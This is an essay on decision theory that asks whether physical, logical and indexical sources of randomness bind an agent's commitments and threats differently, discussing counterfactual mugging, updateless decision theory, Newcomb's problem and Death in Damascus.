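# Does the source of randomness matter for an agent's commitments and threats?

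## Three kinds of chance and the bet that separates them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Game theory covers cases where the result also depends on other agents' choices. In both, agents often let chance decide part of what they do. For example, two heirs who cannot agree on who gets the house toss a coin, and a blackmailer might vow to publish a letter only if a die lands on six.

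Chance can come from a coin toss, from an agent's uncertainty about which copy it is in a world that contains several copies of it, or from a digit of pi that nobody involved has calculated. All three can look like even odds beforehand, but decision theorists disagree about whether they bind the agent in the same way once the result is known.

A *commitment* binds an agent to a later act, whatever it may prefer when the time comes. A *threat* is a commitment to harm someone who does not comply, and carrying it out usually harms the threatener too. An agent *precommits* when it binds itself before it learns the news that would tempt it to back out.

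### Counterfactual mugging

The disagreement is clearest in a thought experiment that Nesov (2009) posted to a web forum in *Counterfactual Mugging*. (Korff had earlier devised much the same case, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007.) Omega is a perfectly honest being that can predict what people would do, even in situations that never come about. It tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and so it asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and your answer has no other consequences.

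Before the toss, the sum is easy. A policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, since no money changes hands either way. After tails the sum is just as easy and comes out the other way: paying costs $100 and refusing costs $0. Both calculations are correct. They differ in what the person doing them knows.

Because the possible gain is 100 times the payment, paying can be the better policy even if the agent doubts that the coin is fair. If heads has probability *p*, paying is better whenever 10,000*p* is greater than 100(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 1/101, or just under one percent.

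If you had known about the deal in advance, you could have precommitted to paying. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if you refuse Omega. With that contract, you would pay on tails because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. Hardly anyone disputes that signing would be sensible. But in the story you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you never have the chance to sign. The remaining question is whether you should still pay, as you would have committed yourself to do.

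Threats have the same structure, which is why this odd story matters to bargaining. Suppose the blackmailer's victim refuses and the die lands on six. Publishing the letter now gains the blackmailer nothing and may land him in prison. His vow could only have helped him earlier, by frightening the victim. Like you after tails, he faces a loss whose benefit would have come only if events had gone differently.

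The problem can also arise without an all-knowing being. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it, while someone who knows how she plays tries to judge what she holds. If her card is low, she would do better to show it. But if she always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high, so she can't keep her high cards secret. Hiding a low card is like handing over the $100, because she does worse when she draws low in order to benefit when she draws high.

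### The same bet on a digit, and on a copy

Later the same year, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaced the coin toss with a mathematical fact. Omega now announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and because 8 is even, it asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, it would have paid you $10,000, provided you were someone who pays when the digit is even. Decision theorists call a mathematical fact used this way a *logical coin*. If you hadn't worked out the digit and gave even odds on its parity before the announcement, your expected gain from being someone who pays is still $4,950.

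The phrase "if the digit had been odd" is harder to make sense of than "if the coin had landed heads". It seems that the coin might have landed heads, but that the 10,000th digit of pi could only have been 8. Nesov thought this intuition was false and proposed to give the phrase about the digit a meaning by editing the agent's code, but that proposal has its own difficulties.

An agent can commit to an action that depends on such a digit before it knows the digit. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) sketches how a program might do it. One function works out whether the millionth digit of pi is odd, and a second function pays if the first returns "odd". Even if the agent cannot run the first function yet, it can contain both, and Omega can read them and see what the agent will do. Any trouble with logical coins therefore lies in whether an agent without such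 functions should pay anyway after learning the digit.

In another version of the bet, both results happen. Suppose Omega copies you overnight and puts the two copies in rooms that look the same from inside. It asks the copy in the first room for $100, and it pays the copy in the second room $10,000 if it predicts that the first will hand the money over. A policy of paying earns the copies $9,900 in total, or $4,950 each on average. This is the same average as before, but it is now taken over two people who both exist, and the one who pays knows that the other receives $10,000.

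Physics may supply such cases without a copying machine. On the many-worlds, or Everett, interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with two possible results has both, on separate branches of the world, with a successor of the observer on each. Nesov anticipated that readers might take comfort from this, so he stipulated in a postscript that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches and almost no successor receives the $10,000.

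### Three questions about a source of chance

These versions of the bet use physical, logical and indexical randomness. Physical randomness comes from an event in the world, such as a coin toss or a quantum measurement. Logical randomness is uncertainty about a settled mathematical fact that one has not computed. Indexical randomness is uncertainty about which place, copy or branch one occupies, and it can remain even when one knows everything the world contains. Three questions help to tell them apart.

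| | Can thinking alone reveal the result? | Does the other result exist anywhere? | Was the result settled before the offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical: a coin toss | No | No, if there is only one world | Depends on when the toss took place |
| Indexical: which copy am I? | No | Yes, for another copy | Both results are facts; the copy does not know which is its own |
| Logical: a digit of pi | Yes, given enough computation | No | Always |

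*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between uncertainty that thinking can resolve and uncertainty that it can't. Suppose a computer has an input wire and an output wire, and runs a program you know. You might be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss you did not see. You cannot work out how the coin landed by reasoning. Or you might be unsure because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi and you have not done the calculation. In that case, you need only time to work it out. Indexical uncertainty is like the coin toss in this respect. Two copies in identical rooms have the same evidence and the same thoughts, so neither can work out which room it is in by thinking.

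The question about existence matters because people may care about the answer. Someone who wants a rare plant to survive somewhere could reasonably prefer to stake the last seeds on a quantum split rather than on a digit of pi, even at the same odds. On the many-worlds view, the quantum split is certain to save the plant on one branch, while the digit of pi saves it everywhere or nowhere. This difference in what is at stake is easy to confuse with a difference in whether a commitment binds, which the example does not show.

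Timing separates the digit from the coin less well than one might expect, because both were settled before Omega made the offer. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), by a forum member writing as MBlume, explores this point with an urn holding a single marble, red or blue, which may have been there for years. Omega looks inside and asks you for 1,000 units of utility if the marble is blue. If it is red, you get 1,000 units on the usual condition. One reply was that a ball already in an urn is as random as a coin flip so long as you do not know the result. That seems right as an account of uncertainty. If there is a line between the coin and the digit, it would have to be that the coin's outcome was once open and the digit's value never was.

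MBlume also worried about which probability to use in the calculation. With equal stakes of 1,000 units, paying is the better policy only if red was more likely than blue, but your estimate of red's probability may have risen and fallen for years as evidence came in, and it is unclear which estimate counts. This question hardly arises with a fair coin, because nobody knew anything about the result until it landed, but it is unavoidable with a digit of pi, because any reasoner can change its estimate at any moment by doing some arithmetic.

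Whether anything in the world was ever open in the required sense is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, philosophers mostly agree that chance, if it exists, is an objective feature of the process that produces an event rather than a measure of someone's ignorance. The best candidates come from quantum mechanics. Classical physics, on the conventional view, is deterministic and contains no basic chances, so an ordinary coin toss may owe its randomness to our ignorance of how the thumb moved. The toss would then be more like the digit than it looks, because facts we didn't know would have fixed the result all along. The difference is that we would have to observe those facts and could not work them out by thought alone.

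Some sources fall under two headings. A quantum measurement is physical randomness, but if the many-worlds view is right, it is also indexical. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, place the uncertainty after the branches have split but before the observer has registered the result. At that point the observer knows that both results have occurred but not which branch this is. They also argue against treating every branch as equally likely; quantum mechanics gives each branch a weight, and the weights can differ. Nesov suggests another mixed case, in which the position of the digit is treated as random. If Omega had rolled dice to pick the 10,000th place rather than the 10,001st (where the digit is 5), the parity would depend on the dice as well as on pi, and "it might have been odd" would make ordinary sense.

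### How a digit of pi can have a probability

So far the digit has had even odds because that seemed natural, but standard probability theory does not allow this. One of its laws is that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfect reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, so it must give the 7 probability one. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the denial gives the 7 probability zero.

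Under the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of personal probability, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply fully only by computing the digit, even when the computation would cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of computation without leading to paradox. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking answered that the same problem arises whenever someone has not yet worked out the logical consequences of what they know.

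In Omega's bet, an agent that complied fully with Savage's theory would give probability 1 to "the 10,000th digit is even" from the start. It would therefore always value the policy of paying at exactly −$100, never at $4,950. The logical version of the mugging is a problem only for reasoners who have to work out mathematical facts, as all real reasoners do.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, observes that most people, if asked about the 10^100th digit of pi, would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one in ten. They would do so even though the digit isn't random and, when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) turned this habit into a criterion for methods that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. A good method should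 arrive at the right frequency on any sequence of sentences whose truth values look like independent tosses of a biased coin.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced the following year, derives the one-in-ten answer from a condition about betting. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 50% is ready to buy or sell that share at 50 cents. A slow process of deduction produces proofs day by day, so shares gradually pay out. Traders can bet against the prices using any strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader, risking only a limited sum, can make unlimited profits from it.

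For example, suppose the reasoner keeps assigning a price of 15 cents to each claim in a long list, where each claim states that some very remote digit of pi is a 7. If about one claim in ten turns out true, a trader who sells a share of each collects 15 cents a share, pays out 10 on average and keeps 5. The trader can repeat this without limit because the digits never end. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. Only prices that converge to 10 cents prevent this exploitation. For claims about whether a digit is even or odd, the same reasoning leads to 50 cents. Once the deductive process reaches a particular digit, the price of the claim about it moves to $1 or to zero and stays there.

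The theorem behind this requires the digits to be *pseudorandom* relative to the reasoner, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a set of positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. It also holds only in the long run. A logical inductor would still count as one if its beliefs were wrecked for a single day, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the 10,000th digit in particular. This weakness is tolerable for Omega's bet, because paying is the better policy at any probability of "odd" above 1/101.

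A list of claims settled by real coin tosses would almost surely pass the same test of pseudorandomness. A logical inductor therefore assigns the same probability to an uncomputed parity as to an unseen coin toss. If the source of randomness affects what an agent should do, it must do so through something other than the probabilities.

### The decision theories

The answer may depend on the rule by which an agent turns beliefs into choices. Several rules have been proposed, and decades of debate have produced no consensus among them (Sjölander 2026, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*). The usual way to introduce them is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if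 it predicted that you would take both.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news, meaning the act with the highest expected utility given that the agent performs it, E[U | act]. Taking one box is good news about what is inside. Its expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both, so the evidential agent takes one box.

*Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects. The agent calculates the expected utility of each act, E[U | do(act)], by supposing that an outside intervention sets the act and that everything the act does not affect stays fixed. The money is already in the box or it is not, and taking the second box adds $1,000 in either case, so the causal agent takes both.

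*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes the theory of that name, arguing that evidential reasoning preserves too many correlations between an act and the world and causal reasoning too few. An agent following the theory chooses as though it were fixing the output of its own decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of it. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, where a causal agent defects.

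*Updateless decision theory* changes the state of knowledge from which the agent chooses. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before some piece of information arrived, whereas an updateful agent picks the act that looks best given everything it now knows. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats this distinction as separate from the one between evidential, causal and functional theories, so each of the three has an updateful and an updateless form. Standard functional decision theory is updateless because it chooses whole policies, which map observations to acts.

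This second axis determines whether an agent pays in the original mugging. An ordinary updateful agent, whether evidential or causal, refuses once it learns that the coin landed tails, because it compares −$100 with $0. An updateless agent chooses its policy without taking tails into account, so it compares an expected $4,950 with $0 and pays. It pays even if its notion of causation is the ordinary physical one, because Omega's prediction still depends on its policy.

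Updatelessness is easier to accept in Parfit's hitchhiker than in Omega's coin toss. In the hitchhiker case, an example in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a selfish driver who is good at detecting lies finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to town only if it will really pay $1,000 on arrival. An updateful agent would have no reason to pay once in town. The driver foresees this and leaves it behind. An updateless agent would pay, so the driver rescues it. When Omega's coin comes up tails, however, an agent that pays loses the money and has gained nothing from being the kind of agent that pays.

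The distinction between updateful and updateless agents is not enough when the bet depends on a digit of pi. The formulas that MacDermott and colleagues use separate what the agent has observed from what it believed at the start, and an updateless agent sets aside the observations. But an agent that calculates the 10,000th digit has not observed anything. If its starting beliefs obey the ordinary laws of probability, they already assign probability 1 to the correct digit, so an agent that is perfectly updateless about observations will value the policy of paying at −$100 and refuse. To pay, it would have to choose as if it were still uncertain about the digit, even after calculating it. This is *logical updatelessness*, which means being updateless about the results of one's own computations as well as about observations. *Embedded Agency* notes that even ordinary updateless theory makes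 sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation it might end up in. An agent that has not yet done the mathematics may be unable to say what those situations are.

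## Two views on which the source makes no difference: pay for both, or refuse both

Some decision theorists think an agent should pay Omega even after working out the digit, for the same reason that it should pay after seeing a coin land tails. Others think it should keep its money in both cases, because it knows that paying will cost $100 and gain it nothing.

### Writing a program that will face Omega

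Vladimir Slepnev argued for paying both times in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, which he posted in 2012 under the name cousin_it. He imagines an AI that must write a successor program to face Omega's bet on the millionth digit of pi in its place. The AI cannot compute the digit, but the successor will have enough computing power to do so. The AI receives the successor's winnings and bears its losses.

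The outcome depends only on whether the successor would pay when Omega asks, so the AI writing its program only has to choose whether it will pay or refuse. With a successor that would pay, the AI gains $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, while with one that would refuse, it gains and loses nothing. Choosing to pay is therefore an ordinary bet on an unknown digit, and an AI that considers odd and even equally likely should take it. Its successor will then pay the $100 even when it has a proof that the digit is even.

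Slepnev's last step applies this to the agent itself. An updateless agent already does what it would have bound itself to do, so it doesn't need to write a successor. It should treat Omega the way it would have programmed a successor to, which means paying even after calculating the digit. To do this consistently, the agent would need what Slepnev calls a "logical prior", a fixed set of starting probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using after it learns which statements are true. This made him uncomfortable, because the agent would accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after working out that 2 + 2 = 4. He asked his readers whether there was a way to avoid this conclusion.

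Refusing to bet on digits, to avoid the problem at the start, looks like a plain mistake when it means turning down $10,000 against $100 on a digit you know nothing about. Ignorance of mathematics is also hard to separate from ignorance of the world. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a safe that holds a written note of some ordinary fact, and whose combination you could find by solving a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels just like not knowing the answer to the problem.

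The AI's ignorance when it writes the program is a more promising place to look. If the AI already knows that the digit is even, setting the bit to "pay" is certain to lose $100, so it will write a program that refuses. Another commenter made this point using the statement that 1 is not equal to 1 as the "coin". Any agent would have known in advance that the statement was false, so no agent would have committed to pay on it. Slepnev's argument for paying therefore covers only mathematical facts that you once had to bet on without knowing them.

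The argument depends mostly on its last premise, that an agent should do what it would have programmed a successor to do. Everything before it concerns what an ignorant AI should build, and someone who would refuse Omega can accept all of that. According to a reply in the same thread, a fixed logical prior is very likely the right answer if you want to know what kind of AI to write, but the problem seems much harder if you want to know which decision theory to follow yourself.

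But this premise isn't specific to digits, so the same argument leads to paying on tails when a coin replaces the digit. If your reason for paying on tails is that you would have built a program that pays, you need a further reason to refuse on an even digit. The argument therefore supports treating the two cases alike more strongly than it supports paying in either. Those who think you are bound to pay in the coin case but not in the digit case usually give as their further reason that impossible worlds have no value.

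The card game in *Embedded Agency* shows the same thing without an exotic predictor. Alice's expected loss is 50 cents if she shows her low cards, and 25 cents if she visibly commits beforehand to showing nothing. If the dealer instead chooses between high and low by the parity of a remote digit of pi that neither player can work out, her opponent has no more information than before, and the commitment still halves her expected loss.

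### A random position, or a great many digits

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov suggested choosing the digit's position at random, which gives another argument for paying. The position then plays the same role as the coin in the original bet, so "if the digit had been odd" can mean "if Omega had asked about position 10,001".

He also explained why fixing the position makes it harder for Omega to find out what the program would have done in the other case. In the random-position game, the program receives the position as an input, so Omega can change that number and run the program again. When the position is fixed, the program has to calculate the digit's parity itself. That calculation might be scattered through the code with nothing to mark it, so Omega would first have to identify the parts to change.

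The random-position reading supports paying, but only by adding physical randomness to the bet. If you know that Omega was always going to ask about position 10,000, that reading gives you no reason to pay.

One can get a similar result from a large number of games instead of a random draw. About half of the remote digits of pi are odd. Suppose that 1,000 agents with the same policy each face Omega over a different digit, and that nobody has picked the digits to favor either side. If they all pay when asked, together they receive about

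500 × $10,000 − 500 × $100 = $4,950,000

which is $4,950 each. Every dollar of this is real, and no digit has to be anything other than what it is. A commenter on Slepnev's post made this observation about a related bargain, guessing that in "almost exactly half" of such games across parallel universes the two sides would have swapped roles. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, considers a version with a single digit. Perhaps in some other world Omega has bet on the opposite parity of the same digit, and your choice is tied to the choice that somebody like you makes there.

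If it applies, this is a good reason to pay, even for agents who don't care about impossible worlds. Their uncertainty is now indexical. They know the digits, or could, but each is one of many players, some of whom are on the winning side. The reason applies only if an agent cares about what those winners receive and its choice is linked to theirs. The digits must also balance out, and *Disentangling* points out that in many real problems the mathematical facts could come from a fixed rule unknown to the agent rather than from a fair spread.

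The commenter who counted the games agreed that cooperation is right if one cannot isolate the thought experiment from its other instances, but said he was confused about what to do if one can. If there is only a single game over a single digit, with no other players, the case for paying depends again on Slepnev's successor.

### The case for keeping the money

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential agents refuse to pay Omega once they know that the coin landed tails, although both would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. They would refuse for the same reason if the coin were replaced with a digit that they knew to be 8.

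The intuitive case for refusing is that, unlike Parfit's hitchhiker, someone who pays after tails has received nothing for the money. Payers do better by $4,950 on average, but that average includes the $10,000 from heads, and heads did not happen. The dispute is over whether that $10,000 should still count, so a refuser can fairly object that anyone who cites the average is assuming the answer.

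*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* sets out a general philosophical form of this complaint, an argument that no requirement of reason holds between an agent at one time and the same agent later ("diachronic" means across time). On this argument, acting rationally is doing what makes most sense from your present perspective, which doesn't include what you believed or cared about last week. You would then have no more reason to act on your old estimate of the digit, from before you calculated it, than on your old view of the coin.

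The refuser still has to explain why people with the opposite policy tend to end up richer. Causal theorists face the same challenge in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that people who take one box nearly always end up far richer, but maintains that taking both is the rational choice. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* reports the philosopher James Joyce's defense of this position, which is that the people who took one box had better options and could have had $1,000 more by taking both. On this view, being rational means only doing the best you can with the options you have.

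The same defense applies to Omega. When Omega asks you for $100, you can either lose $100 or lose nothing. The people who got $10,000 were never in your position. An evidential theorist can agree, even though she takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because by the time Omega asks, she already knows that the $10,000 isn't coming, and paying would give her no evidence that it is.

### Should the refuser have rewritten itself?

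The position is harder to accept when we consider the agent's situation before the result. An agent that knows it will refuse expects to get nothing from the bet. A device that forced it to pay would make the bet worth $4,950, so the agent should be willing to spend nearly that much on the device to protect itself from its own later reasoning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem of a series of choices that serves a person badly even though each choice seems well suited to what they want. There are two well-known responses. *Sophisticated choice* means predicting what you will do at each later point and planning around it. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will refuse to pay Omega, so it signs a contract that penalizes refusal if one is on offer. Otherwise it doesn't plan to pay, and accepts that it won't get the $10,000. *Resolute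 choice*, whose best-known account is Edward McClennen's from 1990, means adopting the plan that looks best at the start and then carrying it out. A resolute agent pays without a contract.

Sophisticated choice is consistent in the sense that the agent doesn't make plans and then abandon them, as someone would who sincerely intended to pay and changed their mind after tails. But if the agent could choose before the toss which kind of agent to be, it would choose to be one that pays, so it doesn't endorse its own method.

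Some philosophers think this counts against a theory. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a decision theory *self-recommending* if it counts itself among the permissible options when you use it to choose a decision theory. The test assumes that you don't yet know which decisions you will face but have probabilities for them. A strategy for picking then has a value that depends on how good its picks turn out to be. Pettigrew shows that many rivals to expected utility theory fail the test and argues that this counts against them. The published version, *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek), raises the problem for theories that make room for attitudes to risk. For some ways of being uncertain about future decisions, such a theory forbids the strategy of picking as it recommends.

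Savage-style expected utility theory does not have this flaw, but that doesn't vindicate the agent who refuses Omega. In Pettigrew's setting, a strategy matters only through the options it picks. Omega also rewards people for what they would have picked in a case that never arises, so a strategy can leave an agent worse off even if each of its picks is the best one available. An expected utility maximizer that will refuse Omega would therefore recommend against its own strategy if asked before the toss. Whether you see this as a fault in the agent or a trick by Omega depends on how often you expect to meet predictors.

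Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give a way to tell harmless cases of this kind from harmful ones. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit to one box before the predictor examines the agent, because the commitment could affect what is in the box. After the examination it would take both boxes. They don't count this reversal as a fault, because by then nothing can affect what is in the box. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent reverses itself in the same way when it sees what they contain.

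They contrast this with a trap of their own, the *Adversarial Offer*. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so buying loses him 25 cents on average. But a causal buyer treats the contents as fixed. He knows at least one box must be full, so he gives at least one box a 50% or higher chance of containing the money. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, so he buys it.

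Then they add an earlier step. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can see that he will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He has lost 20 cents for certain, when he could have lost nothing by refusing on both days. Nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify the change in his view of buying a box, which changes only because on Tuesday he is the one making the choice at that moment.

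Refusing Omega looks more like the harmless kind. The agent changes its mind because it learned how the coin landed, and nobody makes a guaranteed profit from the change. So I think the rewriting argument alone does not show that the refuser is irrational. It does show that the refuser wouldn't choose to build an agent that uses its theory, which matters much more to a designer than to someone facing Omega. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski takes up the designer's question formally. He studies which properties of an AI system will last when the system can modify itself, and sketches first results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

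One difficulty for resolute choice is deciding how far back the agent should go to find its plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal agent that follows whatever policy it would have committed to before its first decision. On Thursday it decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. Because its first decision came before the scan, it takes one box. Without the peppermint, its first decision would have been on Saturday and it would have taken both boxes, but such an unrelated decision shouldn't change what it does in Newcomb's problem. They also don't know how the policy would handle their own trap if the Monday decision belonged to the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory.

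### When thinking closes the window

So far the refuser has treated coins and digits alike, apart from wanting to bind itself before the result. But it has longer to do that in one case than in the other.

*Disentangling* calls an agent that has bound itself in this way "Son of X", where X is the theory it started with. An agent using X foresees problems like Omega's and permanently commits to acting as it would have wanted to when it made the commitment. The commitment can cover digits as well as coins, because the agent can keep using the probabilities it assigned to mathematical statements when it committed. It cannot cover anything the agent already knew by then, and it does not help an agent that is "born into" the problem, meaning that it meets Omega before it has had a chance to change itself.

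Causal and evidential agents also get different results from binding themselves after the prediction. Suppose you rewrite yourself on Tuesday and then learn that Omega made its prediction on Monday. If you started as a causal agent, you still refuse, because your rewriting can't have caused the prediction. If you started as an evidential agent, you can still pay, because rewriting yourself on Tuesday is evidence about what Omega predicted.

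Thinking about a coin flip doesn't end the opportunity to commit, which lasts until you look at the coin or somebody tells you how it landed, but thinking about a digit of pi can end it. Suppose you hear on Monday that Omega will ask about the 10,000th digit on Friday. If you sign a contract at once, signing is worth $4,950. If you first spend a few moments on a computer and find that the digit is 8, signing is worth −$100 and you will decline, even though no news has reached you from outside.

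This is also a difficulty for Oesterheld and Conitzer's test, which is whether an event separates the earlier point of view from the later one. A coin toss is clearly such an event. For a digit, the event may only be the agent finishing a calculation, which it could have done sooner or put off. The agent does know more afterwards, so I think the defense still works, but it is odd for a commitment to depend on when the agent does the calculation.

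An agent that calculates the digit early might try to profit from it. If the digit is odd, the agent could then sign the contract and claim the $10,000 as somebody who would have paid on an even digit. This fails if Omega imagines the agent also calculating the digit and finding it even, because the agent would then never sign or pay. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers an agent that knows both the digit and how Omega will doctor its beliefs for the test. Its best move is to rewrite itself to pay exactly when it has the doctored beliefs, so that it collects the reward without being willing to pay on a real even digit.

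There is one more way in which a refuser might come to treat the two sources differently. Omega has to make its prediction somehow, and perhaps it does so by running a simulation of you. If so, you could be the simulation. Paying would then cause the real you to receive $10,000, and even a causal agent should pay if it gives this possibility a probability above 1/101. (It should also care about the real one's winnings. *Disentangling* warns that Omega could simulate a version of you with different goals, and that the whole idea breaks the rule that Omega is honest, since it would be telling the simulated you something false.)

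If the source is a coin, Omega only has to tell the simulation that it landed tails, but if the source is a digit, a simulation that checks the arithmetic will catch the lie unless Omega interferes with the arithmetic too. One commenter on Nesov's post assumes that Omega does interfere. If Omega tests you by editing your code, then when your own check gives the answer "even", you can't tell whether the digit is even or the check has been altered, so you should act as if you didn't know. An agent that trusts its own calculations might therefore pay on a coin and refuse on a digit, even if it doesn't care about worlds that don't exist.

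### Tossing a coin against a predictor

Agents can also use a source of randomness to choose between actions, so that a predictor can't tell what they will do. In that case, a causal agent cares a great deal about what the predictor can foresee.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a thought experiment about this in 2014. Death tells you that he has an appointment with you tomorrow in either Aleppo or Damascus. He chose the city long ago by predicting where you would go, and he is very rarely wrong. If you go to the other city, you live. For a small fee, a merchant offers to choose your city by tossing a coin, and even Death can't predict how it will land.

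Following Lu's account of the numbers, let survival be worth 10 and the fee be *d*, and let *a* be your probability that Death is waiting in Aleppo. A causal agent values its options like this:

- Go to Aleppo: 10(1 − *a*)
- Stay in Damascus: 10*a*
- Toss the coin: 5 − *d*

Whatever *a* is, one of the first two is worth at least 5, so the causal agent never pays for the coin. Yet the coin would cut its chance of dying from nearly 1 to 1/2. An evidential agent, which treats its own choice as evidence of where Death is, values each city at close to 0 and pays for the coin. Ahmed took this to refute causal decision theory. Lu names Soares and Levinstein among those who accepted the point and offered another theory. Their paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), offers functional decision theory.

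Schwarz replied in a blog post, *Dicing with death*, that the verdict depends on what Death can predict. A causal agent that leans towards Damascus becomes more confident that Death is there, and starts to prefer Aleppo. The only place where its deliberation can settle is exact indecision, and then something other than reasoning has to break the tie. To the agent, this tie-breaker looks like a coin toss, and it costs nothing. Schwarz works out the average scores for each combination:

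| What Death can predict | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-breaker only | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's case is the third row, the only one where the evidential agent does better. Even there, Schwarz thinks the score of 0 needs to be re-examined. If Death can predict the tie-breaker, staying undecided means certain death, so the causal agent will want to do something else. But once it settles on a city, the other city looks better, and if it settles on the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks slightly better because it saves the fee. No option is stable, so the theory may have nothing to recommend. Schwarz also notes that an evidential agent would toss the coin even if it meant losing both arms. Yet if you were confident that you were going to toss, you would think Death had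 no idea where you'd end up, and walking to Aleppo and keeping your arms would seem better.

Lu objects to the story itself, arguing that anyone who finds Death's powers believable must explain how he can foresee so much but not the coin toss. Lu thinks that once we explain this, the intuition in favor of tossing fades. That seems to me to ask too much of a thought experiment. We can easily imagine a predictor who knows a person's habits very well but knows nothing about a quantum measurement.

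The Adversarial Offer raises the same issue with less at stake. Suppose the seller has filled one of the two boxes. If the buyer lets an unpredictable coin pick his box, he finds the $3 half the time and makes 50 cents on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a causal buyer never strictly prefers to toss. He is willing to toss only when he considers the boxes equally good, and then he could just as well break the tie alphabetically, which the seller can predict.

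The seller doesn't have to predict the buyer very well, either. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can still profit by putting a little over $2 in the box instead of $3, as long as the amount is below $2/(1 − 2ε). For example, if she is right 51% of the time, she could use $2.02. To the causal buyer, at least one box still looks worth a cent more than its price, while the seller expects to pay out 0.49 × $2.02, or about 99 cents, for every dollar she takes. He is safe from her only if he is completely unpredictable, and most people are predictable even when it makes them lose. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that by October 2020 had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

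A seller can also punish the use of a coin. In one version, she watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she sees him toss one. A causal buyer then won't toss, because tossing would cause him to lose his dollar. He goes back to choosing a box himself and loses money on average. Hiding the result of the toss doesn't help him if he can't also hide that he is using a coin.

A digit of pi is a weaker defense than a coin. Suppose the buyer is a computer program with no access to outside randomness, and it picks its box by whether a digit far into pi is odd or even. If the seller doesn't have time to calculate that digit, it protects the buyer as well as a coin toss would. But a seller who has read the program and has a faster computer can work out the digit before she fills the boxes, and will put the $3 in the box the buyer won't pick.

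## The view that a coin toss binds and a digit of pi does not

Some decision theorists would pay Omega when a coin toss has gone against them but refuse when a digit of pi has. They think learning how a coin landed differs in kind from learning what a digit is.

On this view, when you see that a coin landed tails, you learn which of two possibilities you are in, and the one where it landed heads still counts. When you calculate that the 10,000th digit of pi is 8, you learn something about which possibilities exist. There was never one in which the digit is odd, so a payment of $10,000 there is worth nothing.

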